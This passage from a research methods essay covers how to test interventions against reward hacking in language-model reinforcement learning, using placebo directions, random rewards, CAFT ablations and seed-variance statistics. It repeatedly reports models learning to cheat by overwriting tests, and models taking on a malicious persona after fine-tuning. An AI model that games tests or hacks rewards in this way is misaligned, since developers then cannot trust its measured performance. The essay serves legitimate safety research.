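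The margin should come from the claim under test. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves a muscle's force, possibly by making the muscle more acidic. Earlier work suggests that halving the force this way would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, so the researcher might set the margin at 0.1. If the measured change falls within that margin, acidity can't be a sufficient explanation. Similarly, if a paper credits a mechanism with lowering the hack rate by 15 points, a difference within a 5-point margin could count against that claim. The same margin would be useless for testing a claimed gain of 4 points, because the full gain would fall within it.

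The FDA guidance sets a related limit for trials meant to show that a new drug works by showing it is about as good as an old one. The margin can't exceed the smallest effect that the old drug reliably has over a placebo, because otherwise a drug with no effect could pass. When theory gives no basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample could reliably detect. That seems risky for model training, because a laboratory with only three training runs would get a very wide margin.

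If the only question is whether the elaborate method is better, the researcher needs just one of the two tests, the one that can rule out an advantage larger than m. It doesn't matter how much worse the method might be.

### A placebo that worked

A method that beats the baseline usually differs from it in several ways, so the win may not come from the one its paper names as the cause. GRAFT without routing was a useful control because it removed only the routing, the claimed cause, and kept the extra adapters and the clean training.

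A placebo is another way to separate the effects of a method's components. In medicine, a placebo controls for everything that might affect the patient except the drug itself, including natural recovery and the effect of being in a trial. A method built on a direction needs a placebo direction, obtained in the same way from an unrelated concept.

In a July 2026 study, the experimenter tried to replace GRAFT's monitor, which flags hacks, with a steering vector, a direction in activation space that stands for a behaviour. The experimenter computed the vector from about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions to programming problems, by averaging the differences between their activations. During training, the vector determined whether each answer updated a quarantine adapter or a second adapter that stays in the finished model. The experimenter hoped that deleting the quarantine adapter would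 remove the hacking.

The experiment used the same model, Qwen3-4B, and the same test-overwriting loophole as *Steering RL Training*. A full run would have taken more than 40 hours on the available hardware, so the experimenter cut it to five by inserting about four ready-made hacks into each batch of 32 answers for the first 30 steps. The vector seemed to work perfectly, but so did a placebo vector that contrasted vampires with werewolves.

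| Direction used for routing | Hack rate after deleting the quarantine adapter |
|---|---|
| Hacking versus honest solving | 0.0% |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.0% |
| Random | 9.4% |
| No routing | 32.3% |

The inserted hacks explain this result. They were "off-policy", meaning that they came from another source, while the model had written everything else in the batch. A router could therefore separate hacks from honest answers by detecting text the model had not written, and almost any meaningful direction was good enough for that. Inserting an equal number of honest solutions from the same source would have removed much of this difference between the hacks and the honest answers.

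The hacking vector did better than the random direction, so the experiment would have looked like a success if that had been the only control. But the random direction wasn't a fair match, because the two meaningful vectors lay in the part of activation space that the adapter uses and the random one didn't. The evidence that the random direction did worse is also thin, since each evaluation used 32 problems and a hack rate of 9.4% is three hacks.

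#### The corrected setting

The experimenter then ran the training without any inserted answers and saved the model at the first point where it produced both hacks and honest solutions. The new test was whether a vector could pick out the hacks among these answers. The measure was an F-score that favours precision (the share of flagged answers that really are hacks) over recall (the share of hacks that the vector flags):

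F = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A vector with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.3 scores 0.60, and swapping the two values gives 0.34. The experimenter favoured precision because gradient routing tolerates missing labels. This choice also assumes that routing tolerates false alarms less well, which the original routing papers didn't test because they varied only the missing labels.

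| Where the vector came from | True labels | Pairs written by the model | Hand-written pairs | Vampires versus werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Weight gradients | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Inside the adapter | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Adapter output | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

No vector made without labels scored above 0.5, and full training runs confirmed that such vectors were too imprecise for routing. Among the vectors computed from weight gradients, the placebo did better than the one from hand-written hacks. In the last two rows, the vector from the model's own pairs did better than the true-label column, slightly in one and clearly in the other, although that column was meant as an upper limit. True labels set an upper limit on the information available, but a simple linear vector doesn't necessarily make the best use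 of it.

#### Initialisation without a router

The study's last experiment dropped the router. It split an adapter into two halves, starting the quarantine half along the hack-minus-honest direction and the other half along its opposite. Both halves then trained on all the data. The hope was that hacking would be easiest to learn in the quarantine half, which already pointed that way. With both halves active, the trained model hacked in 52.9% of its answers. Resetting the quarantine half to its starting values reduced this to 19.5%, a fall of 63%, and the model solved 17.2% of the problems.

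The sign-reversed control, which swapped the two starting directions, had a hack rate of 22% and solved 15% of the problems. It differed from the original version by only 2.5 points in hacking and about 2 points in solving, and the evaluation was small. The experimenter sees some effect of the sign in this, but most of the reduction seems to have come from something the two versions share, such as discarding half of what the model had learned. A better control would reset half of an adapter that had an ordinary starting point. The study's runs with other initialisations don't provide this control because they kept the whole adapter. They also trained for 40 steps instead of 30.

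### Random and reversed directions

Random directions are the easiest controls to run, and they often have no effect. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), adding a vector for analogies to a model's activations raised the model's score on one measure of writing from about 3.22 to 3.94, while adding random vectors of the same length left the score unchanged. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane, and found that using a plane made of two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models.

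In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering with a random direction lowered the measured rate of social events in generated stories by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. A researcher who compared the learned direction only with no steering would have counted this general disturbance as part of its effect. The learned direction still had a large effect of its own: at the greater strength, the rate was 33.9 points above the random control when steering one way and 24.9 points below it when steering the other way. The experiment used only one random direction, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary with others.

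Another test is to reverse the direction's sign. If adding a direction increases a behaviour, subtracting it should usually reduce it, as it did for analogies in *From Geometry to Behavior*. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found directions in the outputs of attention heads that identify examples of a concept well but suppress the concept when added and promote it when subtracted. A researcher who tried only the expected sign might conclude that such a direction was useless, or that it made things worse for some unrelated reason.

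How well a direction detects a behaviour can also differ from how well it controls that behaviour. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared several ways of computing a direction in a 70-billion-parameter model, along with random and shuffled-label controls, and scored each for detection and control. The direction that best controlled when the model used a tool was almost at right angles to the activations it acted on. Wu and Tang's controls showed only that a placebo direction is worse at detecting hacks. Testing the claimed mechanism therefore requires putting the placebo through the same training run as the real direction.

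Chance is often too weak a baseline for a claim of detection. One test examined a direction meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. The direction scored 0.99 at separating tests from real use, where 0.5 is chance, but 0.81 on new wordings in a matched format. Controls based on random directions, prompt length and formatting alone reached about 0.64. The direction's advantage over these controls was therefore 0.17, about a third of the 0.49 advantage over chance in the first result.

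### Splitting concept ablation fine-tuning in two

Some methods, such as concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), combine two mechanisms in one operation. CAFT ablates chosen directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning but not afterward. This is meant to let the model learn its task without relying on the unwanted concept. In emergent misalignment, for example, the model should learn to write insecure code without taking on a generally malicious persona.

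Let h be the activations at one point in the model, v the direction for the concept, and q the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations that the later layers receive. Ablation changes h to h − (h·v)v. By the chain rule, the gradient that travels back to earlier layers changes in the same way, to q − (q·v)v. CAFT's developers separated these effects by applying one change at a time:

| Version | Activations sent forward | Gradient sent back |
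|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | h | q |
| Full CAFT | h − (h·v)v | q − (q·v)v |
| Activation part only | h − (h·v)v | q |
| Gradient part only | h | q − (q·v)v |

The activation part alone subtracts (h·v)v but treats it as a constant, so the subtraction doesn't affect the gradient. The tests used two models, Qwen and Mistral, with directions found by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. On one model, the activation part alone did almost as well as full CAFT. On the other, it didn't reduce misalignment at all, and the gradient part alone achieved most of CAFT's effect.

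The same method can succeed for different reasons in different models. The gradient change appeared unnecessary in the first model, but that result didn't generalise to the second. The two effects also may not be additive, because changing the activations changes the loss and therefore q.

The gradient part is closely related to gradient projection. If a weight matrix W produces h = Wx, its ordinary gradient is G = qxᵀ. Replacing q with q − (q·v)v gives

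G' = G − v(vᵀG)

This is the output-side projection from the second section. Matrices earlier in the network also receive a changed signal, so the gradient part of CAFT does more than project the gradient of one matrix.

It is unclear why the activation part worked on only one model. One suggestion is that it can act like preventative steering, which adds an unwanted direction during training so the model doesn't need to learn it. If ordinary activations have a negative component along v, setting that component to zero moves them towards the persona. Setting the component to its average value instead would avoid this shift and still block the gradient, so comparing the two would test the idea.

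A newer result suggests that projection works better on activations than on the weight gradient. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found four directions for a reckless persona in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Projecting this subspace out of the activations during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0% across three seeds, while projecting out a random subspace of the same rank changed nothing. Projecting the persona subspace out of the weight gradient had almost no effect, leaving 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% in the control.

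The random subspace rules out the explanation that removing any four dimensions is enough. But the successful projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was training on. It may have blocked learning in general along directions the task needs, which would make the zero less impressive. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues had better results with gradient projection, but they took their directions from the weight change of an earlier run. Nadaf's negative result is stronger evidence against one way of choosing the directions, on one model, than against gradient projection itself.

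### Random rewards as a placebo

In reinforcement learning, a random reward can serve as a placebo. The researcher assigns each answer a 1 or 0 by coin flip, regardless of its content, and changes nothing else. All behaviours then receive the same average reward, so an unbiased training algorithm doesn't move the model in any particular direction on average. If the model still improves, the information in the reward can't be the reason.

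*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared different rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The model's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. A researcher who tested a new reward only on this model could have reported a gain of 20 points even if the reward carried no useful information. On Llama and OLMo models, the same spurious rewards mostly improved accuracy little or reduced it.

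The untrained model's reported score may have been too low. Critics put its accuracy at 64.3%, according to Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper. If the final scores stand, the gain from random rewards falls to 6.5 points and the gain from correct rewards to 14.2. Random rewards then produce a little under half the gain of correct rewards, compared with almost three quarters in the original figures. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained this way should at least beat the untrained model with a better prompt.

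#### Where the gain comes from

Shao and colleagues point to the model's existing habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers before training with random rewards and in more than 90% afterward. The model couldn't run the code, but its answers that included code were more often correct. When the researchers induced the habit without training, by making every answer begin with a sentence about solving the problem in Python, accuracy rose by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo models, which fits the idea that random rewards help only when a model has a useful habit to strengthen.

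Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can strengthen a model's existing tendencies because clipping in GRPO favours whatever the model was already likely to write. Clipping limits how much a token's probability can grow in one update, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore rise by 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. When they switched clipping off, accuracy no longer rose consistently and instead went up or down depending on the seed.

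Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test the algorithms themselves. RLoo and REBEL, which follow the true gradient more closely, left accuracy unchanged, as theory predicts. GRPO and the related PPO changed it considerably. GRPO improved the model with one seed and harmed it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards the choice that was more likely at the start.

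Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, take a different view of clipping. They derive a limit on the bias it introduces and conclude that this bias is too weak to teach the model anything directly. In their account, clipping mainly makes the model's answers less varied, which doesn't guarantee better answers. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models.

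Other researchers suspect memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to test problems that had leaked into Qwen's training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the parts of the network that retrieve the memorised answers. Shao and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. On competition problems written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Chen and colleagues reply that contamination can't explain gains in other model families.

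The placebo is useful even while this dispute continues, because it measures how much improvement happens without an informative reward. It is less useful for dividing up the gain from a real reward. Correct rewards may have contributed more than the difference between 29.1 and 21.4 points, since they could have produced part of the same improvement in another way. The share of answers with code rose and later fell under correct rewards, but stayed high under random rewards.

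*Reasoning or Memorization?* also uses an inverted reward, which gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones. This is equivalent to reversing the sign of a direction. For a method that penalises suspected hacks, shuffling the suspicion scores among the answers to each problem would be a closer placebo. The penalties would stay the same size but would no longer be connected to hacking.

### A design for testing a new method against projection

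Suppose a new method scores every training answer along a hacking direction v, routes the suspicious ones to a quarantine adapter, and deletes that adapter after training. It is claimed to work because v separates hacks from honest solutions. The researcher computes v from 200 labelled answers. The baseline, gradient projection, uses the same 200 answers to find the average difference between the gradients of hacks and honest solutions, then removes that direction from every update.

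Before training, the researcher fixes two measures and a margin for each, for example 5 percentage points for the hack rate and 3 for the share of problems solved. A run with no intervention checks that the model learns to hack at all. The other runs change one thing at a time:

| Control | What changes | If it does as well as the full method | If it does clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | Every answer updates both adapters; deletion stays the same | The extra parameters or the deletion explain the gain | Routing contributes to the gain |
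| Placebo direction | v comes from an unrelated pair of concepts | The meaning of v doesn't matter; look for a shortcut in the data | The gain depends on what v represents |
| Random subspace of equal rank | Several random draws replace v | Any split or disturbance of this kind is enough | General disturbance is an unlikely explanation |
| Reversed sign | −v replaces v | Separating the answers matters, whichever side is deleted, or v has no effect | The gain depends on deleting the side with the hacks |
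| Shuffled labels | The researcher recomputes v after mixing up the labels | The labels add nothing | The method uses information in the labels |
| True-label upper bound | Real labels for every answer replace the scores from v | v is already good enough | Not a limit after all; check the labels and the routing code |
| Equal tuning budget | Projection and routing each get the same number of trial settings | Any earlier lead came from tuning | Tuning doesn't explain the lead |

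The row for true labels is most informative if the upper bound does much better than the full method, because that means routing works and the direction v is the weak part. If even true labels fail to reduce hacking, a better direction won't help.

Several of these controls need changes before they apply to the projection baseline. Reversing the sign does nothing to an ordinary projection, because

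(g·(−v))(−v) = (g·v)v

Reversing the sign of a direction does not change an ordinary projection, because the two minus signs cancel. A sign-reversed control is informative for steering, for routing by a score, and for one-sided projections, which act only when the component along the direction is positive.

Shuffling labels can fail as a control in a similar way. It would fail for the matched pairs of Uppaal and colleagues, because their edit hardly depended on which text was labelled toxic. A better control for a method like theirs would pair hacks with other hacks and honest answers with other honest answers, so that the differences contain no contrast between hacks and honest answers.

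Two projections of equal rank can also remove very different shares of the gradient. On average, a random subspace with k of d dimensions contains k/d of a vector's squared length. For four directions out of 5,120, as in Nadaf's experiment, that is less than 0.1%. A learned direction may remove a hundred times as much, so some of its effect could come from the smaller update. Researchers should therefore log the share that each version removes. A further run could shrink the whole gradient by the same amount as the learned projection does, without changing its direction. The runs should be compared at settings where they learn the intended task equally fast.

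The tuning budget should cover the choices that matter for each method. If each method gets twelve trial settings, those for routing might vary the learning rate and the score at which an answer goes into quarantine, while those for projection might vary the learning rate, the number of directions and how often the researcher recalculates them. The researcher should choose the final settings using only data that a developer would have, which rules out using a perfect hack detector reserved for the final evaluation.

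The runs are most useful together. Suppose the model hacks in 79% of its answers without intervention, 14% with projection and 5% with the new method, and solves the same number of problems with either method. If the version with no mechanism also reaches 5%, the new method beats projection, but not because of routing. If that version hacks at 30% and the vampire direction at 5%, routing matters regardless of what the direction means, as in the study with inserted hacks. If the versions with no mechanism, a placebo and shuffled labels all stay near 30%, the paper's explanation has good support in this environment.

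If projection also reaches 5% and the interval for the difference stays within the margin, the argument from a tie applies, provided that an environment with a harder loophole can still reveal a difference between the two methods. All of these runs need repeating with several seeds, so the full set takes a lot of compute. A researcher who can run only two of the controls should probably choose the version with no mechanism and the placebo direction. The first tests whether routing matters, and the second would have exposed the inserted hacks.

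## Seed variance: how few runs create apparent gains

Two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce one model that cheats in half its answers and another that almost never cheats. With three runs per method, a comparison can show a large gain where there is none, even if each model is tested on thousands of prompts.

### Runs, prompts and answers

A measured hack rate varies for three reasons. Training again with a new seed gives a different model. A different set of test prompts might contain harder problems, on which the model is more likely to cheat. And a model that samples its answers may solve a problem honestly on one attempt and cheat on the next.

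If R runs each give K answers to the same N problems, the uncertainty in the average hack rate is roughly

variance of the average = A²/R + B²/N + C²/(R × N × K)

where A, B and C are the standard deviations between runs, between problems, and between repeated answers to one problem. (A full version would add a term for problems that affect some runs more than others.)

Sampling more answers per problem shrinks only the last term. Suppose three runs have hack rates of 0%, 0% and 45%, so A is about 26 points. Suppose also that B is 20 points and C is 50, its maximum. With 113 problems and ten answers per problem from each run, the runs contribute 15 points of uncertainty, the problems 1.9 and the answers 0.9. Raising K, the number of answers per problem, to 1,000 would produce 339,000 answers but leave the total uncertainty at about 15 points, because the answers would still come from only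 three models.

Sampling more answers helps show which of two finished models is better. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers two models that each solve about half of 164 programming problems. If each model answers each problem once and the analysis ignores that the problems were the same, the models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Wang also warns that experimenters who repeat the training but always test on the same problems leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

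### A hack rate that no run had

In *Steering RL Training*, the test-overwriting benchmark, most runs with an intervention either hardly ever hacked or reached a hack rate of 40–60%. The penalty with a 90% accurate monitor averaged 15% over three runs, only one of which learned to hack often. If the other two hardly ever hacked, the third did so in about 45% of its answers. A developer who trained once with this method would therefore get a model that hardly ever hacks or one that hacks nearly half the time, rather than one that hacks 15% of the time.

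Feedback during training probably explains the split, because it can let a small chance event early on decide how a run ends. In the failed run, whose penalty was too small, the few hacks that the monitor missed around step 50 grew to a fifth of all answers by about step 100. Screening can fail through a different kind of feedback. When the monitor discards more than half of the answers, the batch shrinks, and the few hacks it misses have a large influence on the update.

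The benchmark's significance test doesn't account for variation between training runs. For each of the 113 test problems, the experimenters averaged the scores of 30 answers, ten from each of three models. They then used a paired t-test on these averages to compare each intervention with training in the environment without the loophole. Because the test treats the problems as the random sample, a significant result means that these particular models would probably also differ on new problems, but it gives no information about what new training runs would produce.

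The choice of unit can change the result. Suppose the three runs with rates of 0%, 0% and 45% are compared with three clean runs, and the 113 problem averages have a standard deviation of 10 points. With problems as the unit, the standard error is 0.9 points and t is about 16, which is very strong evidence of a difference, but with runs as the unit, the standard error is 15 points and t is 1, which is little evidence of one.

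The experimenters warn that "looking at only a single run would often have led to incorrect conclusions". Some of their comparisons between methods are also weak if each run counts as one observation. Across five monitors with three runs each, hacking exceeded 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. An exact test gives p = 0.33, so the advantage of penalties could easily be chance. The evidence is weaker still for the linear probe's apparent advantage over the 90% accurate monitor when both served as penalties. Hacking exceeded 20% in none of the probe's three runs and one of the monitor's three, and a single such run among the six would make one method look better even if the two were equally effective.

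The evidence on programming performance is better. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3), and this comparison did use the training run as the unit of analysis.

### What three runs can show

If an intervention fails in one run out of three, there is still a (2/3)³, or 30%, chance that three runs all stay clean and the intervention appears to work perfectly. More generally, if the true failure rate is p, the probability of three clean runs is (1 − p)³. This stays above 5% until p reaches 63%, so three clean runs can't rule out the possibility that the intervention fails more often than it works.

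A similar limit applies to comparing two methods with three runs each. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the two-sided exact p-value is 0.10. If the methods are equivalent, all 20 ways of dividing the six results between them are equally likely. The new method gets the three best results in one of these and the three worst in another, so the p-value is 2/20.

| Runs per method | Chance that all stay clean if one in three breaks out | 95% upper bound on the breakout rate if all stay clean | Smallest possible exact p-value |
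|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 63% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 20% | 53% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 13% | 45% | 0.008 |
| 8 | 4% | 31% | 0.0002 |

Getting the upper bound below 10% takes 29 clean runs.

The exact test doesn't use the size of the gap, so it can be too conservative. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model with two kinds of reward, using three seeds for each. The baseline runs succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of tasks like those in training, and the new method averaged 20.8 points more. The exact p-value is 0.10, but a gap about 20 times the baseline's standard deviation is very unlikely to be due to chance. A t-test uses the size of the gap, but it isn't reliable for hack rates that are either near zero or near 50%.

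### How large the spread is

The problem first drew attention in experiments with simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), but the p-value is probably too small because the test compared whole learning curves, whose points aren't independent. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some will show large differences by chance. Even so, anyone who saw only the two average curves could have taken them for different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

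Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured the problem on 26 Atari games. They ran each of five algorithms 100 times, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The usual summary, the median score across games, took 50 to 100 runs to estimate reasonably well, but most earlier papers had used three or five.

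Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found similar instability in language models that solve mathematics problems. They tested nine finished models with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the widest spread on tests of only 30 or 40 questions. When they retested published models under the same conditions, most of the gains from applying reinforcement learning to one small reasoning model were not significant. For example, developers had reported improvements of 10–15% on several tests for one set of models, but one of those models scored 28.9% on a competition test, compared with 28.7% for its starting model. Reinforcement learning did produce significant gains in models that had not already learned to reason at length.

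Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small tests, but their seeds only changed how a finished model sampled its answers, so averaging over ten of them still evaluates only one training run.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They compared datasets and training schedules for weeks, and built five more datasets to improve accuracy, before repeating one configuration with three seeds. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain. The usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test questions, was ±3.4 points.

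The low-scoring run also did not answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Its low score may therefore reflect an occasional breakdown, like a breakout of hacking, rather than ordinary variation. Not every measure was unstable, since all three models almost always reasoned in Greek.

#### How many runs a gain needs

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement learning for language models, gives the standard formula for the number of runs:

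runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

In Verma's experiments, the standard deviation between training runs was about 5 points. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the 5% significance level requires 16 runs per method for a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Verma applied this standard to earlier findings from the same project and retracted one, a claim based on a single seed that storing weights in 4 bits did not reduce quality.

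The spread between checkpoints of one run, or between test prompts, can't replace σ in the formula. A few runs don't estimate σ well either. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they needed about 11 runs per method for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points. They used a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three runs, but the 95% confidence interval for that estimate is 2.3 to 27.7 points. With those limits, their formula gives anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs per method.

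The spread also depends on the method. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compares a method that trains an input image with two more conventional ones. On one task, the image method's three runs ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%, while the runs of each other method varied by no more than 1.6 points, so researchers can't assume a new method is as stable as its baseline. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a small language model, most standard deviations over three seeds were between one and three points, but one reached 6.9.

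A few runs are enough when the effect is large compared with the noise. *SD-Search* (2026) trained two reinforcement learning methods with five seeds each. The methods averaged 42.8% and 40.4%, both with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The paper calls the gap consistent rather than significant, although it would be significant in an ordinary t-test.

### The best of ten equal configurations

Tuning can create an apparent gain even when all configurations are equally good. If a researcher runs ten such configurations once each, the best result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true mean. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations for two configurations and 2.2 for fifty. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the best of ten will on average look about 6 points better than a baseline run once, even if the two methods are identical.

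Breakouts make the problem worse. If a method has a breakout in two runs out of three regardless of configuration, a researcher who tries ten configurations once each has a 98% chance of getting at least one run without a breakout.

Some researchers used to select their results quite openly. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions that several known codebases included a search for the best random seed. Henderson and colleagues criticised papers that reported only their top runs. Selection can also happen within a run, when researchers report the highest score reached during training. Agarwal and colleagues found that one Atari algorithm, CURL, owed its apparent lead over an older one to this practice. The older algorithm far exceeded CURL's published result when scored the same way.

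Even without deliberate selection, the main run in a paper can be a lucky one. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new method with GRPO on competition mathematics. With the main seed, the new method solved 8.6% of problems on the first attempt and GRPO solved 7.6%. With the other two seeds, the new method trailed GRPO, by 8.3% to 8.4% and 8.2% to 8.7%. Its average lead over the three seeds was 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the main seed alone. The new method solved more problems at least once in 256 attempts with every seed, so that gain is more convincing.

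Giving both methods the same number of trial configurations makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves both winning scores too high. The remedy is to retrain the chosen configuration with new seeds and report only the new runs, as Lucic and colleagues did in their GAN comparison. Averaging three runs per configuration during tuning would also reduce the false gain, from 6 points to about 3.6.

### Interquartile means, bootstrap intervals and paired seeds

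The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for collections of many tasks, where a few extreme scores can dominate an ordinary mean. In their Atari tests, it detected improvements with far fewer runs than the median did. But it is a bad summary of reward hacking. If six runs have a hack rate of 0% and two have 50%, the interquartile mean is 0%, because it discards both runs that hacked. Listing every run's hack rate would be more useful.

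A bootstrap interval shows how much an average might change with different runs. The researcher draws runs at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original experiment, then averages their results. After repeating this thousands of times, the researcher takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The researcher must draw whole runs, because drawing individual answers would treat answers from the same model as independent.

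When there are several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues resample runs separately for each one and then combine the scores. Their intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs per task but too narrow with three. A single task can need more runs. In one example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), several kinds of interval based on ten runs missed the true mean, and the bootstrap needed about 20 runs to be accurate. With three clean runs the bootstrap is useless, because every resample is also clean and the interval goes from 0% to 0%.

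Pairing means training both methods with the same seeds and analysing the differences. It helps when seeds that raise one method's score usually raise the other's too. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) used three shared seeds, which controlled data order and answer sampling. The new method led by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, and a paired t-test gives p = 0.012.

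Pairing didn't reduce the noise here. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.61 points, compared with about 0.47 if the two methods' results were unrelated. The p-value also assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which three pairs are too few to check. A test that uses only the signs of the differences can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs, and needs six to get below 0.05. In reinforcement learning, sharing a seed may help little because the two models soon write different answers and so learn from different data. It is more likely to help in supervised fine-tuning, where both models keep seeing the same examples in the same order.

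### When a run is too expensive to repeat

Tests of safety methods are often much smaller than a large model's full training run, which nobody can afford to repeat ten times. Runs on the test-overwriting benchmark took about three hours on four GPUs. Even those that needed an extra GPU to store activations cost about $60 each, so 20 of them would cost about $1,200.

With larger models, researchers can repeat only the stage that differs between methods. *MLToolBench* did this with its 35-billion-parameter model by starting all the reinforcement learning runs from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The results cover the stage where the reward differed but leave out variation from earlier training. Researchers can also repeat the comparison on a smaller model, although breakouts may be more or less common there.

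Reducing the noise sometimes takes less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, a version with 4-bit weights had about a third of the standard deviation of the full-precision version, which cut the required number of runs from 56 to about 7. The result applies to 4-bit training and may not hold at full precision.

Verma also defends using a single seed when results within the run are very stable, citing a test of faster text generation as an example. The same argument would fail for reward hacking, because a clean run looks perfectly stable, with a hack rate near zero on every prompt, yet a run with another seed may start hacking.

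A developer who can do only one training run can still learn how often that model cheats, which they need to know before releasing it. The right way to measure this is to sample many answers to many prompts. But a single run can't show that the safety method caused a low hack rate, or that the method would work again.

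## Short runs and the difference between delay and prevention

A model that hasn't cheated by its last training step might have started a few steps later if training had continued. Running more seeds doesn't rule this out if every run ends at the same step. If a safety method only slows training, ten runs of 200 steps can all end without cheating even though all ten would have been cheating by step 300.

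### Gradient routing in a gridworld

One of gradient routing's original experiments placed an agent, a diamond and a ghost at random on a 5-by-5 grid. An episode ends when the agent reaches the diamond or the ghost. In supervised episodes, the agent earns +1 for the diamond and −1 for the ghost. In the rest, it earns +1 for either. The developer wants the agent to seek the diamond every time. But the agent can see a flag that marks supervised episodes, so it can learn to seek the diamond only when the flag is on and otherwise go to whichever is easier to reach.

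Other researchers later repeated the experiment with 1% of episodes supervised and eight seeds per method. The plain learner, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, improved, peaked and then got worse as it learned to exploit the unsupervised episodes. With routing, performance dipped, then rose to a higher peak than the plain learner's. The full run favoured routing, but a comparison that ended during the dip could have favoured the plain learner.

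The researchers then added early stopping to the plain learner. They held out half of the supervised episodes from training and kept the version of the agent that did best on them. This brought the plain learner roughly level with routing, which kept a small lead because early stopping can't raise the plain learner's performance above its own peak.

The researchers chose the early-stopping settings by hand. At other levels of supervision they drew the settings at random, but they read routing's results off the original paper's graph by eye, so the match there is only approximate. It is also unclear why the decline showed up in the held-out episodes, since an agent that behaves well whenever it sees the flag should keep doing well on supervised episodes. These episodes would show a decline if the agent got worse under supervision too, or if the experimenter turned the flag off and still scored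 the true outcome, but the researchers don't say which applied.

### The BERT precedent

Early work on fine-tuning BERT had a similar problem. Researchers usually trained for three epochs, or passes through the data, and on small datasets the results varied so much between seeds that they invented techniques to stabilise them. One of these, Mixout, randomly resets parameters to their original values during training.

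*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) tested plain fine-tuning for 20 epochs, with a correction to Adam's early steps that the usual code had left out. On a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy over 25 seeds was 50.9% with the usual recipe, 65.3% with Mixout and 67.3% with the longer plain fine-tuning. Mixout's best run was still higher, at 74.4% against 71.1% for the longer fine-tuning.

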